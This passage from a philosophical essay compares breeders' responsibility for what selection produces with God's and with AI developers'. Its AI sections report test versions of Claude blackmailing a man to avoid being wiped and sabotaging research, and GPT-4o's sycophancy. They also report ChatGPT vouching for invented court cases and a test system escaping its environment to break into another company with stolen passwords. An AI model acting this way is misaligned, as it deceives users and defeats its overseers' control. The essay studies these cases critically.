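The breeders also had evidence. According to a press release from the Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals, which brought the case, the kennel club's own general secretary drew attention to the problems in the 1960s. The society is not neutral, but the country's veterinary association also made a public appeal in 2017 about dysfunctional breeding, particularly of Cavaliers. After that, breeders could not plausibly claim that the pain was unexpected.

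They also had the power to stop. Generations of inbreeding had left few Cavaliers with larger skulls to breed from, but breeders could still cross Cavaliers with other breeds. In 2018 the Cavalier club decided against a trial of such crosses, although kennel club experts had asked for one. Barnes (2023), in *Norwegian Supreme Court upholds ban*, points out that these crosses remain lawful.

The court was deciding what the law allows, not who deserves blame. The breeders in the case were representatives of those who followed best practice, and by the time of the appeal both sides agreed that the courts should lift the order forbidding these particular breeders to breed Cavaliers. A breeder who scanned every dog and pressed for outcrossing would be much less to blame than one who did neither. Buyers have some responsibility too. Haga says that people must stop asking for unhealthy breeds, and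 Fakti's *Why Norway Banned Cavalier Breeding* reports that Norwegians may still buy and import Cavaliers.

Two of the five judges would have allowed the breeding of Cavaliers to continue. They thought parliament had left decisions about established breeds to regulators, and noted that the health problems had long been known and that breeders were working on them. These may be good reasons for judges not to intervene, but the longer people have known about a harm, the harder it is to excuse them morally for causing more of it.

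A breeder might also say that a sick Cavalier has no complaint, because its only alternative was never to exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Perhaps the dog is no worse off, but the breeder could have bred other dogs that would not have been in pain. It is a poor reason to prefer the sick dogs that the others would have been different dogs.

The bulldog club looked at how badly some dogs were breathing and banned breeding from them. In the wild, a breathless animal may also leave fewer young, because predators catch it, but natural selection involves no one who could treat the animal's distress as a reason. The club may have acted partly for fear of a lawsuit, but its members could still understand that struggling for breath is bad for a dog.

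### A God who creates by selection

If breeders are responsible for the suffering they cause by selection, a God who created animals by selection seems responsible for far more. Ruse, who defended nature against Williams's charge of immorality, thinks the charge against God is very strong. He asks how a loving and all-powerful God could have set in motion a world that depends so systematically on cruelty. Christians often explain evil as an unavoidable result of giving humans free will, but Ruse thinks that explanation fails here, since an eagle chick that kills its nest mate is not misusing free will.

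The biologist David Hull put the charge more harshly, describing the God of the Galapagos as "careless, wasteful, indifferent, almost diabolical" (quoted in Wahlberg 2024, *Natural Selection, Scarcity and Evil*).

By the standards we apply to breeders, God's position looks worse than theirs. An all-knowing God is never surprised, and an all-powerful one can always stop. (If God had human beings in view from the start, then the process was not natural selection in the strict sense, which requires that no mind represents the endpoint. That would make no difference to the caterpillars that wasp larvae eat alive.)

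Wahlberg, a theologian, replies that natural selection is harmless in itself. When resources are plentiful, slower-breeding variants need not die out and may even increase in number. Animals starve and fight because resources are scarce. If God is to blame for anything here, Wahlberg says, it is for permitting scarcity, which people knew about long before Darwin.

Wahlberg then argues that scarcity serves a purpose. When researchers grow RNA viruses with plenty of what they need, the viruses become smaller and simpler, because small molecules copy faster. In nature, organisms have to take resources from competitors, which favours more complex abilities and can also favour cooperation. Selfish individuals may do better than cooperative ones within a group, but groups with many cooperators grow faster and can replace other groups. He concludes that Darwin's theory makes the problem of evil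 easier to solve, since it gives God a reason for permitting scarcity.

This changes the charge but does not answer it. If a breeder kept her dogs short of food so that the strongest would win, she would have to show that what she was trying to produce justified their hunger. She could not defend herself by saying that selection is harmless when there is enough to eat.

Wahlberg also argues that it makes no difference how many millions of years animals have suffered. If a world with suffering animals is good, he asks, why would it not be good for a long time? But if the suffering is a harm accepted for the sake of something else, a longer period of it is a greater harm.

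### Intending and foreseeing

A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt but does not intend the pain. People intend both what they ultimately want and the means they choose to get it. Many philosophers think it is worse to intend harm than merely to foresee it.

In *Divine Design and Evolutionary Evil*, Wahlberg (2022) uses this distinction to defend God. According to Wahlberg, God causes hedgehogs to walk slowly across roads, knowing that cars will kill many of them, but intends only that they behave like the slow animals they are. Similarly, God wants living things to act on their natural tendency to survive and reproduce, and foresees that some will evolve into malaria mosquitoes or HIV.

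The Cavalier breeders could say the same, since they intended the head shape and, at least in recent decades, foresaw the pain without intending it. We excuse the dentist because the tooth needs treatment and she has no painless way to treat it, not simply because she doesn't want to cause pain. So the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm helps God only if there was a good enough reason for the suffering and no better way to achieve its purpose.

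It is also doubtful that all of the suffering is a side effect. Wahlberg accepts that advanced adaptations could not have evolved without the elimination of the losers. If God wanted swift deer and used cougars to produce them, the deaths of the slower deer were part of the method, and God intended them as a means. Wahlberg does think God directly intended predators to exist, as a good part of creation. He offers the distinction between what God intends and its side effects only for particular horrors such as HIV.

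A defender of God could reply that selection required only that slow deer leave fewer young, not that they die in terror. But breeders get the same result by not letting an animal mate. An all-powerful God could presumably have used a gentle method too, so the defender has to explain why it was good to use predation by cougars instead.

### Leaving nature to run itself

One explanation is the free-process defence, which the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne held. On this view, a world whose natural processes run freely is better than one that God controls in every detail. God therefore gave up some control over evolution, and evolution produced HIV.

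Wahlberg rejects this. He sees no meaningful sense in which a virus or an evolutionary process can be free, and if they cannot be free, it is unclear why giving up control would be good. He also follows Thomas Aquinas in believing that God causes everything that exists, and therefore that God's activity cannot compete with that of creatures. A simpler objection is that God would still be responsible for giving up control, just as a rider who drops the reins in a crowded street is responsible for dropping them.

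Wahlberg prefers to call nature autonomous when things act according to their own natures, even if God remains fully in control. He thinks such a world is especially valuable if it also takes part in making itself. Aquinas compared God to a master who teaches his pupils to be teachers instead of just teaching them facts. Similarly, a world that produces new species shares in God's power to create.

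This purpose is grander than breeding a pretty spaniel, but the animals seem to suffer for it in much the same way. A pupil who learns to teach gains something, but it is hard to see what an infant langur gains from taking part in the creation of langurs. Wahlberg also can't argue, as some other theologians do, that creatures like us could not have existed without evolution, because he thinks God could have made creatures of exactly the same types without it.

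He also admits that his account does not explain why God makes so few exceptions. God could let nature run itself and still stop a virus from spreading to humans. Wahlberg points out that the free-process defence does not explain this either. Believers may answer that God has reasons we cannot understand. That could be true, but it would reassure only someone who already trusts God.

All these defences treat God as responsible, since they try to justify the suffering by showing that God had a good enough reason for it. Only something that can act for reasons needs a justification, so if there is no God, natural selection needs none for the same suffering.

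### Responsibility for what a blind process produces

These cases support a general rule. People who use a blind process are responsible for a goal or trait it produces if they chose or could have changed what it favoured, foresaw or should have foreseen the result, and could have stopped. They need not have intended the result, though it is usually worse if they intended harm. They may be responsible without being to blame, if they had a good enough reason. The rule also covers good results, so Belyaev and Trut can take some credit for foxes that enjoy human company.

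The rule does not apply to people who could not have known what their actions would lead to. The people who first tolerated calmer wolves around their camps, thousands of years ago, may have helped start the process that led to bulldogs. They are not to blame for bulldogs' breathing problems, because they could not have foreseen the breed.

Breeders today can less easily plead ignorance, because they can examine each litter before they breed again. They may also know that surprises are likely without knowing what they will be. Belyaev expected tameness to bring other changes, so he had reason to look out for harmful ones. The Supreme Court of Norway similarly read the country's Animal Welfare Act as requiring people to take care where knowledge is scarce. A breeder is not to blame if a litter is born with a painful defect that no one could have predicted, but she would be if she mated the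 same parents again.

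## Designers of trained AI systems

A Cavalier breeder chooses which dogs to mate. The developers of an AI system have further control, because they also write the measure that training works on and can change it whenever they like. But a breeder can see that a puppy has a small skull, while nobody can simply read a model's goals off the billions of numbers inside it. It is therefore less clear than with dogs whether the developers know enough about what they are producing to be blameworthy for it. The finished model, unlike a puppy, can also discuss right and wrong.

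### Gradient descent

Developers train most modern AI models by gradient descent. What a model does depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and training repeats a few steps:

1. Run the model on some examples and compute its loss, a number that is higher the worse the model has done.
2. Work out, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter were slightly larger.
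3. Move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Start again with new examples.

In symbols,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the slope of the loss against each of them, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose a program predicts how long people will wait at a clinic, and its only parameter is the number of minutes it allows for each patient ahead in the queue. The right number is 3 and the program starts at 1. If the loss is the square of the error in this number, the slope at the start is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the parameter moves to 1.4, then to 1.72, and so on towards 3.

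Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, usually start by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages. The company first trains the model on good responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and the company scores them using various "reward signals" and updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

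The training procedure itself is as blind as natural selection, since harm to a user affects the parameters only through the score. This is true even if the people who rate the answers care a great deal about morality. If a rater marks an answer down for cruelty, the procedure receives only the mark, and it would adjust the parameters in the same way if the rater had given the same mark for bad spelling.

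### The trained objective and the acquired goal

In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the base objective is the measure used to train a model. If the trained model itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, that goal is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, with fitness as the base objective and what people want as the mesa-objective.

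They also imagine programmers training an agent to find its way through mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door. All the doors happen to be red, so an agent that wanted to reach doors would get exactly the same score as one that wanted to reach red things, and the score cannot favour either goal. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red objects would reveal which goal the agent had acquired. The warbler's goal was similarly unclear until a cuckoo hatched in its nest.

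The goals can also go wrong earlier, when developers choose an objective that doesn't match what they want. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the example of an algorithm that helped decide which American patients got extra care. Its designers used past medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the algorithm ended up biased against Black patients. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a failure of outer alignment, and the one in the maze a failure of inner alignment. Developers can spot an outer alignment failure by thinking hard about their objective, but to find an inner alignment failure they have to test the model in situations unlike those it was trained on.

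Some of a model's goals may come from the text it first learned to predict. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that models inherit many humanlike motivations this way. Nobody at Anthropic chose those motivations individually. Natural selection presumably helped shape some of them, since the people who wrote the text loved their children and feared death.

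### Whether a single score rules out moral competence

Natural selection is not responsible for anything, but it made the mother at the clinic, who is. Could a blind training procedure also produce something responsible? Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that training a model to maximise a score can never do so. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some limits as not open to trade, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one.
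2. Reinforcement learning needs a single score, so developers have to turn accuracy, safety, politeness and everything else they value into one number.
3. Whatever counts towards a single number can be outweighed by something else that counts towards it.
4. The system always produces whatever scores highest, so it never simply stops.
5. So norms do not govern the system, and it cannot be responsible for what it does.

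Sarma says that if accuracy adds 100 points to a system's score, the system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as doing so gains it 101 points of user satisfaction. This would explain why chatbots flatter people and make things up. In a 2023 American court case, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were.

One objection is that natural selection also works on a single number, fitness, and yet people can follow norms. Sarma replies that selection shaped the human brain but does not control it from moment to moment. People act on dispositions that raised their ancestors' fitness, but they do so without calculating fitness, so they can also stop themselves from acting on them.

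This seems right about people, but the same is true of trained models. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a model's behaviour no longer depends on the base objective once training is over. A chatbot can answer a question without first working out what reward it would have received. The second and third steps of Sarma's argument are about how developers made the model, but the conclusion is about what the model can do. If the inference worked, it would also show that the mother can't follow norms.

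Sarma could answer that a model still selects high-scoring words when it writes. But these scores are the probabilities of words, not totals of everything its developers value. The most probable reply may well be a refusal, after which the model can end its turn. Sarma replies that such refusals are only strong preferences, because clever enough prompts can overcome them. But bribes and flattery can also overcome people's principles, and Sarma says that people who give in have the capacity to stop and have failed to use it. Showing that models lack this capacity therefore requires evidence other than their failures.

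The other steps have problems too. If accuracy adds 100 to the score and user satisfaction can never add more than 10, no amount of satisfaction will outweigh accuracy, even though both count towards one number. Much of ordinary morality also consists of weighing things up. A nurse who decides which child to see first weighs one child's need against another's, and nobody would call her insensitive to norms for doing so.

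Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, proposes a less demanding test, under which a machine's owner can reasonably treat it as an agent if it can regularly give reasons for what it does. For example, a household robot might leave the dishes unwashed and, when its owner asks why, explain that its joints are rusting and that a mechanic told it to keep away from water. Hooker thinks the owner can treat such a robot as an agent even if she could also predict every movement from its program. The same behaviour can have both a mechanical explanation and an explanation in terms of reasons.

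The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Sarma cites research in which the wording of a question biased models' answers, and the models then produced plausible reasoning to support them. People do this too, but it means that fluent talk about ethics is weak evidence of moral competence. A better test is whether a model's behaviour changes when the moral facts change.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude learns that Kyle, a man who is about to have it wiped, is having an affair. Versions of Claude that chose blackmail often wrote first that blackmail might be unethical but that their assigned goal mattered more. After further training, a version wrote that using the affair against Kyle would betray basic ethical principles, and that it should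 accept the decision to wipe it.

The blackmailing versions at least mentioned a moral objection before setting it aside, which natural selection could not do. But in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a different name. Since the name makes no moral difference, Claude's behaviour was a little like that of the shoplifter who would put a coat back only if its price ended in a seven, though less extreme.

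So Sarma's argument does not rule out moral competence in a trained model, and tests like these don't establish it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, says the company hopes Claude will take ownership of its mistakes. It adds that Claude's character can be its own even though it came from training, just as people's characters come from their nature and experience. Most compatibilists would accept the comparison, at least about where character comes from. Even if a model were responsible, its developers would be no less so, though a company might find it convenient if the public blamed the model.

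### Layers of human intention

Hilbert thinks courts can settle who is liable for an AI system's output without deciding whether the system is conscious or has free will. People make deliberate choices at every stage of its life, and Hilbert sorts them into five layers:

| Layer | What people decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | Investors and developers |
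| Training | The data, the design and the feedback | Developers |
| Deployment | The audience, instructions and safeguards | The company offering the product |
| Use | What to ask for | Users |
| Oversight | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Users and operators |

For each layer, a court can ask what the people working at it intended, whether their choices caused a harm they could have foreseen, and how much of the liability they should bear.

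One of Hilbert's examples is *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a lawsuit over the design of social media. Section 230, an American law, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Judge Kuhl held that it protects a company's decisions about what to publish but not its decisions about design, such as adding beauty filters or maximising "engagement", the time and attention people give a platform. The jury awarded damages against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. It also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

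The claims did not depend on showing that anyone had chosen a particular harmful post for a particular user. That is relevant to the moral question, although a verdict doesn't settle it. An algorithm normally chooses the posts, and its designers cannot predict each choice, but they can still be at fault for what they told the algorithm to maximise.

Someone who chooses an objective doesn't necessarily intend the goals that result. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to say that you don't intend the means you take to your chosen end. Her argument gives some reason to hold that a company intends to make its platform hard to leave, if it rewards an algorithm for keeping people there and knows that the algorithm does so by making it hard for them to leave. But the argument doesn't apply to the programmers in the maze example, who reward an agent for reaching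 doors. They did not choose a preference for red things as a means to anything, and they may not know that the agent has acquired one.

Hilbert describes an unbroken chain of intention from the objective to the output, but a chain of causes that begins with intentional acts would be a more accurate description. Parents can intend to have a child and to bring him up in a certain way without intending the burglary he commits at thirty.

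Most of Hilbert's account does not depend on the stronger claim, because it also holds people liable for kinds of harm that they could foresee. Hilbert compares an AI model to a die. The maker of a fair die can't predict each roll, as they could if every side had the same number, but they still chose the odds. Suppose the die does harm whenever it shows the same number five times in a row. The chance of this in any five rolls is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 1,296. If a million people each roll the die five times, the maker should expect to harm about 770 of them, and the fact that nobody could have predicted which ones would be no defence.

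OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Hilbert calculates that this amounts to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their symptoms, since many people have such symptoms anyway. But a company that knows so many of its users may be in this state has to consider how its product will affect them.

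### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, and OpenAI said it also fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had not asked for a sycophantic model, and its published model guidelines discouraged sycophancy. But the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

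An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a bad business idea, and the two signals rate a frank answer and a flattering one like this:

| | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Total if the main signal counts for 90% | Total if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

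Training favours frankness under the first weighting but flattery under the second, though the developers may only have wanted to take more notice of their users.

OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of its pre-launch checks specifically measured it. Some of the experts who tried the new version said it felt slightly off. But the automated tests gave good results, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company has since called this "the wrong call" and accepts that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

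*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He said this after the sycophancy incident, so it does not show that anyone had warned the company in those terms. But the company did not need much expertise to see that people like being agreed with.

OpenAI was responsible by the standard applied to breeders. It chose what training favoured, it should have foreseen that the model might become sycophantic, and it could have held the update back. It seems to have been careless, because it took this risk without measuring it. It acted quickly once it saw the problem. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

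### How far developers control what a model learns

OpenAI could trace the sycophancy at least partly to something it had rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic had also rewarded the blackmail seen in its tests by accident, or whether other training had generalised badly. They concluded that the main cause was that Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests Claude acted on its own and used software tools. With little to guide it there, Claude seems to have treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

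Nobody trained Claude to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic contributed to this behaviour by leaving a gap in Claude's safety training. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in the constitution, where it writes that it can't avoid shaping Claude's personality and identity because, once it decides to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". But whether someone is to blame for an omission depends on what they could have known. Anthropic had a better excuse before it ran the tests than it would have had if it had ignored the results.

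Instead it tried several remedies. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples like the tests, in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 3% |
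| A larger set of the examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The examples of advice were the least like the tests, because the user had the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. They contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the set of test-like examples but worked as well, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 per cent.

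Training a model on cases that resemble a test can improve its result on that test without improving its behaviour elsewhere, so the developers lose a warning sign of a problem that remains. A breeder would make the same mistake if she selected dogs for passing the vet's breathing test and never watched them run.

Other research suggests that developers can influence the goals a model acquires. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had read. The examples in the later training evidently did not determine what the models learned from them, just as the red doors did not determine which goal the agent in the maze would acquire.

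But the influence may not last or reach very far. Although Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, with a similar method, the effects of documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In realistic tests, it made little difference whether a model had read about good AIs or bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, even after training on the documents about the constitution, a model gave different answers when they asked what it believed and when they asked what Claude believed.

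Developers have less control over a model's goals than the word "designing" suggests, so it would be wrong to treat everything the model does as something they chose. They have much more control over whether to release it, what tools to give it and how closely to watch it. If they know that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations, they have a reason to limit what the model can do in those situations until they have tested it there. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested circumstances.

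### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think developers' lack of control reduces their responsibility. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". When a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, neither its programmers nor its users can predict everything it will do, so it seems unfair to hold them fully responsible. This leaves nobody fully responsible if the machine isn't responsible either.

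Sarma calls the gap a mirage. On this view, an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it must rest with the people who design, deploy and use the system. But the system's inability to bear responsibility doesn't mean that some person must bear it, just as no one has to be to blame when lightning burns down a barn. To hold the people involved responsible, we have to show that they had enough knowledge and control, not just that the machine had no moral competence.

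*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) asks how to prevent the responsibility gap. It builds on a theory that adapts Fischer and Ravizza's account of control and sets two conditions. First, the system as a whole, including the people in it, should respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Second, at least one person who designs or works with the system should understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. The paper adds that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

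One of their examples is a car that usually drives itself but expects its driver to stay alert and take over when it sounds an alarm. The manufacturer's advertising stresses how well the car drives alone, and nothing in the car checks whether the driver is paying attention. If the alarm sounded a second before a crash, it would be unfair to put all the blame on the driver, who had a duty to prevent the crash but hardly any power to do so, when the manufacturer could have designed the car differently.

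This is good advice to designers, but it doesn't tell us who is responsible when a company has ignored it. To answer that, it helps to separate a model's general tendencies from its particular outputs. A company can often predict that a model of this kind will sometimes flatter people, invent facts or find an unwelcome way to get a high score, even though it usually can't predict exactly what the model will say to a particular person. Similarly, a zoo fences in a tiger because it might attack a visitor, even though the keeper doesn't know which one.

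Knowing that a system is unpredictable is therefore a reason to take care. Hilbert describes a security test in which operators switched off some of an AI system's safeguards to find out how capable it was. To get a better score, the system escaped from its test environment and used stolen passwords to break into another company. Over four and a half days it took some 17,600 actions, most of which the operators presumably never imagined. But operators who test how well an unrestrained system can hack should allow for the possibility that it will break out of the test environment.

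Some real gaps in responsibility may remain. A company might test a model thoroughly, release it cautiously and still cause a kind of harm that no one had reason to expect. In that case nobody is to blame, as with the breeder whose first litter has an unpredictable defect. This excuse weakens as similar incidents accumulate, and companies can't rely on it if they have avoided looking for problems.

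Victims may deserve compensation even when nobody deserves blame. Like the builder Ed, AI companies take on the risks of a project and stand to profit from it. Hilbert suggests following the example of an American fund, financed by a tax on each vaccine dose, that compensates people for injuries after vaccination. About 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. In cases that depend on fault, Hilbert would have courts presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and require the company to show that it had taken enough care. Victims can rarely find out what went wrong inside a model, while the company at least has access to it.

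### Many hands and competition

Even when someone has been careless, it may be hard to say who. One company may supply the data for a model, a second may train it, a third may adapt it and a fourth may sell it. Within each company, hundreds of people may have made small decisions that, like the changes to GPT-4o, look harmless on their own.

This makes it harder to apportion legal damages, and Hilbert recommends something like the American rules for cleaning up pollution, under which each contributor has to pay a share unless it can show that it shouldn't. It is less of a problem for blame, because a company can be responsible in its own right and one person's guilt does not reduce another's. Employees also have choices. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said publicly that the companies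 were not being nearly careful enough. Employees can also raise a problem at a meeting, which most would find easier than resigning.

Competition between companies raises another objection. AI companies train their models differently. Those whose models please customers get more money to train the next ones, and their rivals copy what worked. This looks a lot like natural selection. If customers like flattery, flattering models may spread even if no company wants to make them, and a company that avoids flattery may lose out to one that doesn't. On this view, developers have minds but are part of a larger, mindless process, like the peahens whose separate choices of mate lengthened peacocks' tails.

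Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It acknowledges that competition, limited time and immature science affect how Anthropic treats Claude and the rest of the world, but says, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

Anthropic's claim that it is responsible seems correct, though a company can't make itself responsible just by saying so. Peahens don't know that their choice of mates lengthens peacocks' tails, while Anthropic describes the pressures on it in some detail and can take them into account. Pressure excuses people only when it leaves them no reasonable alternative. An employee who releases a dangerous model because someone is holding her family hostage has such an excuse. A company that would otherwise lose customers does not, just as a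 breeder can't excuse producing a flat-faced puppy by saying that buyers would have gone to another kennel.

Anthropic's main defence, given in its constitution, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies that care about safety at the forefront than to leave the field to others. This is an attempt to justify what the company does rather than to excuse it, so it takes for granted that the company is responsible for its actions. Whether the justification succeeds depends partly on whether Anthropic is in fact more careful than its competitors.

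Anthropic's record is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses criticisms of the company, including its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. In reply, Amodei cited examples such as the company's delay in releasing a model called Mythos, and Mowshowitz agrees that such choices came at a substantial cost. Competition may help explain why Anthropic dropped the commitments, but the delay suggests that competition does not determine every decision.

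The objection is stronger when applied to the industry as a whole. If caution is expensive, cautious companies may gradually lose ground, and the industry could drift towards models that no one would have chosen. No single company could prevent this by behaving well, but the people who make the rules could. Rawls's point about institutions applies to them, so they are responsible for how they respond to a pattern that nobody intended. When the Norwegian courts stopped the breeding of Cavaliers, the ruling covered every breeder in the country, so those who complied lost no business to less scrupulous breeders there, although buyers could still go abroad.
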